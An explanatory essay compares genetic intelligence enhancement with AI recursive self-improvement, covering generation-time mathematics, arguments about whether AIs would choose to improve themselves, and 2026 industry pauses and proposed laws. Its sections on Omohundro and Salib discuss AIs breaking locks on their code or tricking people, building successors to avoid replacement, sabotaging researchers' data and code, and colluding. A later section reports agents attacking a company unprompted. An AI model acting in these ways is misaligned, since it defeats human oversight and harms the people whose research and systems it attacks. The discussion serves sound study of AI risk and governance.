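Genetic improvement could speed up its own progress only slowly, because a child edited for intelligence would need about 25 years to become a geneticist, while an AI company can train a new model in months. AI could therefore go through many rounds of improvement before edited people completed one.

### Geneticists who produce better geneticists

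*The biological intelligence explosion*, a forum essay, applies Good's reasoning to people:

1. Geneticists find DNA variants that raise intelligence.
2. They edit embryos, or themselves, to carry more of these variants.
3. The edited people become better geneticists and find improvements that the first group missed.
4. They use these improvements on the next group, and so on.

The essay predicts that genetic improvement will stop far short of what AI could reach, because it has to work with living human brains. But it also predicts that genetic improvement will go well beyond today's level, since evolution shaped the brain when food was scarce.

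Another forum essay, *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, suggests that genetic improvement might start to feed on itself before AI improvement does, because useful gene editing seemed closer than human-level AI. It calls the idea speculative and probably wrong. By late 2026 the idea did look wrong, since AI agents were doing much of the routine work of AI research and nobody was known to have edited a person for intelligence.

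Readers of both essays objected to the waiting time. One said that a child from a modified embryo would need about 20 years to contribute anything, and another thought even 12 years was optimistic. A third pointed out that the child would only have to grow up and think of the next improvement, not become a parent, because other people's children could carry it. That's true, but 12 is too young to do genetics research. With time for university and some research training, 25 years seems reasonable, so a child edited in 2026 would start work in about 2051.

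Even then, few researchers would be edited people. One commenter noted that each year's births are tiny in number compared with a workforce of billions, that IVF accounts for only a few percent of births in rich countries, and that cautious parents adopt new reproductive technology gradually. If clinics produced 10,000 edited children a year and one in 100 became a geneticist, the field would gain 100 edited geneticists a year, starting 25 years later. By contrast, a company that trains a better AI researcher can replace every copy of the old one within days.

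The brain's need for energy sets another limit. *The biological intelligence explosion* argues that a modern diet could easily feed a brain that used ten times as much energy. A commenter replied that the limit is blood flow rather than food. The brain already takes nearly half the oxygen from its blood and can't safely take much more, so it would need ten times the blood flow, or about twice what the heart normally pumps to the whole body. The author answered that athletes keep up a similar total effort for hours, but conceded that getting that much blood into the head and that much heat out might be impossible without major changes to the body. A smaller increase might still be possible, and intelligence could also improve through better use of the same energy.

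### Editing adults

Geneticists who could edit the genes in their own brains wouldn't have to wait for a child to grow up. *The biological intelligence explosion* calls it "not crazy" that doctors could safely alter dozens or hundreds of genes in adults within a couple of decades. Each round of improvement might then take a few years instead of 25, at least for variants that still affect a fully grown brain.

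Medicine was a long way from this in 2026. In March 2025 researchers in China attempted the world's first gene-editing therapy directed at the brain, according to The Straits Times' *Death of girl in Chinese gene-editing trial kept secret*. They tried to correct a single DNA letter in a six-year-old girl with a rare condition that caused mild cognitive impairment. She died a week later from a severe immune reaction, and her death became public only in July 2026.

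Palmgren (2026), in *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*, describes a problem that would also affect any attempt to raise intelligence by editing genes in the brain. The editor was too large to fit inside one virus, so the researchers split its instructions between two, and both had to reach the same nerve cell. If each virus independently reached half the cells, only a quarter would get a working editor. Experts doubted that the treatment would have edited enough cells even if it had been safe. All four monkeys in an earlier safety study developed liver damage.

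The University of Illinois' *Genetic Base Editing Treats Huntington's Disease in Mice* (2026) reports success against a fatal brain disease. But Huntington's disease comes from a fault in one known gene, and low intelligence usually doesn't.

### Breeding generations in the laboratory

A commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* proposed a different way round the wait, called iterated embryo selection. In principle, it would work like this:

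1. Scientists test a batch of embryos and choose those with the highest genetic scores for intelligence.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make a new batch of embryos, and choose again.
4. After several rounds, parents have a child from one of the final embryos.

Nobody has to grow up between rounds, so several genetic generations might fit into a few years.

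Scientists can already do part of this in mice. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups. In June 2026 the American company Conception announced that it had made the first early human eggs from stem cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how the company turns cells from a blood sample into stem cells and grows these into miniature ovaries with early eggs inside.

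Those eggs aren't mature, and the announcement is the company's own account. Raj (2026) reports in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* that the company's chief executive said there was "still a lot of work to do" before it would consider clinical trials. According to the review *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease*, nobody has yet made fully working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Sperm may take longer. *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* reports that mouse sperm are the only ones scientists have grown beyond an immature stage in the laboratory.

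Even if iterated selection worked, it wouldn't speed up the feedback. The same scientists would choose every batch with much the same knowledge, because no edited or selected person would have grown up to help them. After ten rounds, they would have one child with a potentially large improvement, and would still have to wait about 25 years for that child's ideas. They also couldn't check between rounds whether a higher score still meant higher intelligence. One commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* therefore expected "a single great leap" at most.

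### Generation time

The philosopher Toby Ord studies how much this kind of delay matters in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He defines "generation time" as the time a feedback loop takes to get from one improved system to the next one it helps produce. In AI, he thinks this ranges from seconds for rewriting the program around a model, to months for improving its main training, to decades for inventing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines.

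In many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite by some finite date. Ord's main result concerns whether this could happen. One version of the growth equation produces infinitely many doublings in about seven and a half years, because improvement in the equation is continuous and every small gain immediately helps to produce the next.

If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, the total gain over any finite period is finite, even if each gain is vastly larger than the last. For example, if no round can take less than a day, at most about 3,650 rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount.

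To state the result formally, let Tₙ be the length of round n, and gₙ the amount that this round adds to capability. Capability goes to infinity by a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … eventually exceeds any number you choose.

If the rounds' lengths have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and finitely many gains can't add up to infinity. If the total gain has a limit, capability can't grow past a certain level, however many rounds there are. But if the lengths have a finite sum and the total gain has no limit, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and together they take capability past every level.

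Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total, and shrinking rounds don't guarantee this. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2 years, but the total for rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involved infinitely many steps in a finite time.

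Here are two of his examples, with the first round set at one year and capability starting at 1:

| | Huge gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n, in years | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| What each round does | Multiplies capability A by 2^A | Adds 1/n |
| Capability after four rounds (about two years) | A number with 620 digits | About 3.1 |
| Infinite by a finite date? | Never | Yes, after about 101 years |

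A process that goes to infinity can therefore be far slower, for a very long time, than one that doesn't.

### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early example of rounds that shrink fast enough. Ord simplifies it to the series that Yudkowsky used in 1996, in which computer speed doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year, and so on. The rounds add up to only 4 years and the gains have no limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold and computer speed becomes infinite by then.

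Solomonoff's own version was more cautious. He assumed that the cost of computing normally halves every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many AI researchers as human ones. He then added the effect of spending. If 10,000 machines, each equal to a human researcher, cost $100 million and people spent $10 million a year on more of them, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they reached it in less than five. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working as they approach it.

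Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and install the new computers. That is a generous assumption, given how long chip production takes. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before. After that, speed doubles every three months and never becomes infinite, but after ten years the computers would be about 540 million times as fast as at the start. If every doubling had taken two years, they would be only 32 times as fast.

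### A hundred training cycles

People and AI both have a minimum generation time, so Ord's theorem rules out infinite capability by a finite date for both. In practice, though, AI could complete many more cycles of improvement in the same period. If an AI company needs three months to train and test an improved model, it can complete 100 cycles in the 25 years that an edited child takes to become a geneticist.

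The table shows the effect of equal gains per round over those 25 years. It measures improvement by how much research someone can do, because a percentage increase in IQ has no clear meaning.

| Gain per round | One human generation | 100 AI training cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times the research | 2.7 times the research |
| 5% | 1.05 times | About 130 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | About 13,800 times |

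Nobody knows whether one round of human genetic improvement would gain as much as one AI training cycle. It could gain much more, especially if scientists made many edits at once or bred several generations in the laboratory. To keep up with AI that gained 1% per cycle, genetically enhanced geneticists would have to do 2.7 times as much research as ordinary ones, which is conceivable. At 5% per cycle, they would have to do about 130 times as much. Selecting the best of ten embryos might add about 5 IQ points, which would fall far short of a 130-fold increase in research.

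The AI's gains could also shrink as researchers used up the easy improvements. If the first cycle gave 5% and each later gain was 5% smaller than the one before, 100 cycles would multiply research by only 2.7 instead of 130. The three-month cycle is also an assumption. If each cycle took a year, a company would complete 25 in the same period, and gains of 5% would multiply its research by about 3.4.

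*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a separate mathematical model that supports the emphasis on delay. In the model, R measures how much further improvement one improvement leads to, after allowing for research getting harder. If R is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow each cycle by at most a factor of R, however much effort goes into the research. With R at 1.5, they could grow about fivefold in a year if the delay per cycle is three months, but would take 25 years to grow by half if the delay is 25 years.

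Ordinary geneticists would still improve their methods during those 25 years, with AI to help them. But that progress would come from AI and from people who hadn't been genetically edited, so it wouldn't be evidence of a biological intelligence explosion.

Genetically edited people might also prefer to work on AI. Commenters on both essays expected that, after a modest increase in intelligence, people would find it easier to program a better mind than to keep changing the brain. Genetic improvement would then mostly contribute to AI progress, and later rounds of improvement would happen at the speed of computers.

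### Dangerously fast without going to infinity

Ord doesn't think his theorem makes recursive self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up further, a decade of progress would happen every year. To convey what such a change would feel like, Solomonoff imagined a century of inventions, including aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, arriving in one year. People would have little time to understand one invention before they had to deal with the next.

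Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines took over the research, then settle at a much faster but steady rate once the rounds of improvement couldn't get any shorter. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit, which might be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

An infinite value can also reflect a small improvement, depending on what is being measured. If an AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate may only have risen from 99% to 100%, and it could still be bad at everything else.

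It would be hard to tell from early data which course AI was on. Ord shows that capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever, yet still be finite at every date. Someone who saw only the first few months might conclude that it was heading for infinity. The outcome depends on how short the rounds of improvement can become, so Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

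## If AI can improve itself, is it inevitable that it will?

Self-improvement isn't inevitable. An AI that could improve itself might have reasons not to, and people could refuse to give it the computers it would need. But an AI could help build a successor without wanting one if people asked it to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did throughout 2026. Whether the process continues therefore depends more on people's choices than on the AI's.

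### Why almost any goal favours improvement

The best-known argument that AI would choose to improve itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he doesn't assume that anyone has built an AI to want intelligence or power. It could have an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess:

1. The AI picks whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A more capable version of the AI would win more games.
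3. So the AI has a reason to make itself more capable, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost.

The same steps work whether an AI proves theorems or sells shoes. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and staying switched on.

Omohundro thought that locking an AI out of its own code would only give it another problem to solve. If it expected a large enough benefit, it would have a reason to break the lock or trick a person into changing the code for it.

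The argument works best for an AI that pursues one goal over a long time and can choose freely how to achieve it. A better version next month doesn't help a chess program whose only goal is to win the current game. Even an AI that has a reason to improve itself may have stronger reasons to do something else. Most people could use more intelligence, for example, but they don't spend their lives trying to get it.

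Omohundro also saw a reason for an AI to be cautious about changing itself. He imagined an agent that loves books until somebody alters it to enjoy burning them, which is a disaster by the agent's original standards. An AI therefore has a reason to improve itself only in ways that keep its goals intact, and it may not know how to do that.

### Why an AI might hold back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this difficulty is serious enough to reverse the usual conclusion. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, defends three claims:

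1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear the result.
2. It would probably recognise the danger and hold back.
3. AIs that wanted to hold back could do so together.

Salib uses "fear" as a metaphor, meaning that the AI would act as if it were afraid. The economist Joshua Gans made a similar case earlier, but his argument, unlike Salib's, depends on the assumption that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower AIs that specialise in gaining power.

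Salib's argument depends on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends. People who worry about AI say a highly capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous to humans. He replies that it would be just as dangerous to a less capable AI that had built it.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips wants a more capable successor. It could try to keep the successor's goals in line in several ways, but Salib finds a problem with each:

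- It could copy its own goal into the successor. But if the goal is "make as many paper clips as I can", then "I" now refers to the successor, and the two AIs compete for the same steel.
- It could train the successor with the same scoring program that trained it. But AIs don't always learn to want what their training rewards. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting.
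- It could make exact copies of itself. But large groups, like companies and governments, often act in ways that their members didn't intend.
- It could keep its weights and get faster chips. Salib considers this fairly safe for the AI, but it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Researchers have seen AIs learn the wrong goal. Salib cites an AI trained to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. The training rewarded only opening chests, but when the AI was moved to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

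This is a good reason for an AI to be wary of training a new model. It applies less to small changes, such as giving the same model better tools, because the weights that determine its goals stay the same.

Salib also expects a rational AI to wait until it has solved alignment, but a reasonable chance of success might be enough. Let a be the AI's chance of achieving its goal without a successor, and b the chance that a successor with the same goal would achieve it. If p is the chance that the successor has the same goal, and a successor with a different goal would always fail, then building one is worthwhile when

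p × b > a, or p > a ÷ b.

If the AI has a 20% chance of success on its own and the successor would have a 90% chance, p needs to be only about 22%. If the AI's own chance is 80%, p has to be at least 89%. So an AI that is likely to succeed on its own has a strong reason not to build a successor, while one that is likely to fail has less to lose by taking the risk.

An AI's chances of achieving its goal also depend on what people do. Salib points out that companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He sees this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for the AI to build its own successor before people replace it. If the AI in the first example expected people to replace it soon, its chance without a successor might fall from 20% to 2%. It should then accept a successor with little more than a 2% chance of sharing its goal.

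### Which ability comes first?

Even if self-improvement is dangerous for an AI, the AI might not realise this until it is too late. Salib therefore considers the order in which an AI could gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then waits until it can align |
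| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

He thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because recognising the risk is easier than improving AI, and solving alignment is harder than either. Millions of people have understood the danger from watching *Terminator 2*, but few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence it.

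By late 2026, models could explain the risk and were doing much of the routine work of AI research, while alignment was still unsolved. Progress hadn't levelled off, and METR found that its pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic. But this is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because people, rather than the AIs, largely chose the work.

If an AI could control its successor's goals, it would lose its reason not to improve itself. Salib answers that alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too, and could make sure AIs had safe goals from the start.

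An AI might find alignment easier than people do. Its goal might be much simpler than human values, and so easier to pass on to an improved version, and it might be better than people at interpreting weights. Salib accepts that AIs well beyond human level would probably solve alignment before people did, so his argument predicts only a delay in self-improvement.

The process could also stop because AIs lose interest in it. In *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, the forum writer bhauth (2023) suggests that an AI's interest in building more intelligent AIs might not survive repeated changes. The first AI might want a successor, while the third or fourth becomes absorbed in something else. If each generation had a 90% chance of wanting to continue, the chance that ten in a row would want to is about 35%.

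He bases this on a speculation that more intelligent people need longer childhoods and tend to drift further from the goals that evolution favoured, for example by having fewer children or becoming obsessed with hobbies. He admits he doesn't know whether this is true. A commenter replied that AIs might not drift in the same way, because they develop under different constraints. Omohundro's argument also implies that each new AI would have its own reason to keep improving itself, whatever its goal has become.

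### When people ask for a successor

Salib applies his argument only to AIs that act on their own goals. In a footnote, he acknowledges that people could improve AI using narrow AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement in his sense.

Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code because people give it the work, not because it has calculated that a better Claude would serve its goals. Although Claude isn't a narrow tool, an AI trained to finish whatever task it receives may have no other goal to protect. If its task is to build a better model, it achieves its goal by building one.

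An AI could still refuse to help with the research. Anthropic imagines that future models might be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve alignment. But a company that wanted to continue could retrain a model that refused or use a different one. Over time, companies would tend to keep the models that help.

Salib thinks AIs could agree not to improve themselves. They might be able to show each other their code, which would make their promises easier to trust, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. At first, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves, and small groups agree more easily.

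AI agents have cooperated against people's wishes in at least one serious case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He says they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". But those agents were working together to achieve something, whereas AIs trying to prevent self-improvement would have to make sure that no capable AI anywhere helped with it.

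The AIs would also have to stop people from improving AI. Salib suggests that they might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. That could slow AI progress, but only if people had already lost control of their AIs, so it would be strange to rely on it for safety.

### Why companies keep going

The main argument that people won't stop is that any company or country that stopped alone would fall behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train any new model until it was sure its safeguards would be good enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

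Game theorists would ask what a company prefers if its rival stops. The table shows two possibilities, with higher numbers for results the company likes better:

| What the company wants most | What it does | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be ahead | Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| To be ahead | Continues | 4 | 1 |
| For everyone to be careful | Slows down | 4 | 0 |
| For everyone to be careful | Continues | 3 | 1 |

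A company that most wants to be ahead does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Two such companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

With these numbers, a company that most wants everyone to be careful would slow down if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be one. Agreement is easier in a stag hunt because neither side wants to cheat, but each still needs evidence that the other will slow down.

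Anthropic's public position fits the stag hunt. The company has said that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable. It supports having the option to slow down or temporarily pause, and expects it would do so if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. But Anthropic warns that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma.

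People also have reasons besides competition to continue developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he also expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. Someone with those last two beliefs might continue even if every rival stopped.

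### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back several times in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). AI company employees had also supported slowing down in a July letter.

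Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

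These pauses show that companies can stop some work when they want to, but not that they can keep it stopped. Releases soon resumed, and by 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all brought out new models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #195*. Some of the work on these models may have been done before the September pause, so we can't tell from the releases how much the pause slowed progress.

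Then, on 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a law for the leading AI companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, not just before a release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
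- Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or using models beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough.

The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement by setting a minimum time between generations, since no such model could help build the next one until its wait was over. If a company needs three months to train and test each model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would make the cycle roughly 65–100% longer. But the company could keep using its older models during the wait, so progress would slow by less than that.

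Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. On the same assumption, this makes each cycle only about 15% longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. If AI is six generations from a critical level once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would add up to just 84 days.

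Anthropic made a larger concession when it decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve alignment and security first. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

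On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. NDTV Profit reports that the limits could rise as safety improved, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. OpenAI proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It also complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

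Some people think these proposals are too weak. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that AI might take over within 6–12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

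Eli Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants to pause AI research first, to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is more consistent than hoping to solve the problem with a domestic slowdown, but it depends on China seeing an American pause as a sign of good faith instead of a chance to catch up.

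The US government showed little interest in forcing companies to slow down. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His administration did agree on a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to get rules that would hold back its rivals, which the company denies. Anthropic does have commercial interests to protect, though a selfish motive wouldn't make its warnings false. Nolan reports that it called for the option of a pause within about a week of filing to go public.

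Governments can quickly impose limits on AI companies without their agreement. In 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricted who could use the models but didn't limit how fast Anthropic could improve them.

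### The example of heritable editing

Scientists have been able to edit human embryos for about a decade, but they have mostly chosen not to make children from edited embryos. Only three edited children are publicly known, which shows that people don't always use an ability they have.

Scientists began setting limits early. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing until it was safe and had broad public support. He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in 2018. The organisers called his claim "deeply disturbing", but they also wanted scientists to work out how trials might be done responsibly. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

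He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later changed its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos.

Many other countries already had bans. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, but it must renew this rule regularly.

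In 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Companies such as Preventive and Origin Genomics were still working towards embryo editing. Many places allow research on edited embryos but prohibit making a baby from one.

Heritable gene editing shows that people in many countries can hold back from a technology for years, with only a few known violations. But it isn't a very demanding test, because the technology doesn't yet work well enough for most people to gain anything by breaking the rules. The restraint would be more impressive if clinics could safely add 15 IQ points to a child and parents still agreed not to do it.

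### Why AI is harder to hold back

A company can start making money from a better AI model within weeks, whereas a genetically engineered child takes years to grow up. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News, and investors who paid that much expect the company to grow.

Countries also have little to lose by waiting on gene editing. If China produced a thousand edited children next year, they wouldn't affect its economy or army for decades, so American scientists would have plenty of time to respond. But a country that fell a year behind in AI might be much worse at defending its computers against attack. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

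Medicine already had a system for enforcing the rules on embryos. Doctors and fertility clinics need licences, which they can lose, and trials usually need approval from an ethics committee. AI researchers don't need a licence to train a model. He Jiankui managed to work in secret despite the rules, but an edited child's DNA carries evidence of the editing. A company can use an improved model internally without telling anyone.

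A single violation could also have larger consequences for AI than for gene editing. If the chance that somebody breaks an international ban is 5% each year, the chance of at least one violation over 30 years is about 79%. A ban on gene editing can survive a violation. He Jiankui's work led to three children and then stopped, but an AI company that broke a ban could use each new model to help build the next. According to Diario TI, Amodei argues for binding rules on similar grounds, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone.

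### Are AI companies easier to watch?

In one respect AI should be easier to control than gene editing. An embryo laboratory can fit into a few rooms, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Only a few factories can make them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Governments could track the chips as they leave the factory, inspect the data centres and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

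However, an inspector can find a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers or train its successor. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that countries needed decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms-control treaties.

Better software also makes the number of chips a less reliable basis for limiting AI. If the computation needed for the same result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years, so a limit on the number of chips would have to keep getting stricter. Amodei prefers limits based on what models can do, though he also wants the United States to restrict chip exports and China's remote use of data centres.

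Inspectors inside the companies could see much more than inspectors at the gate. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The companies would have even more reason to protect those secrets from a rival country's inspectors.
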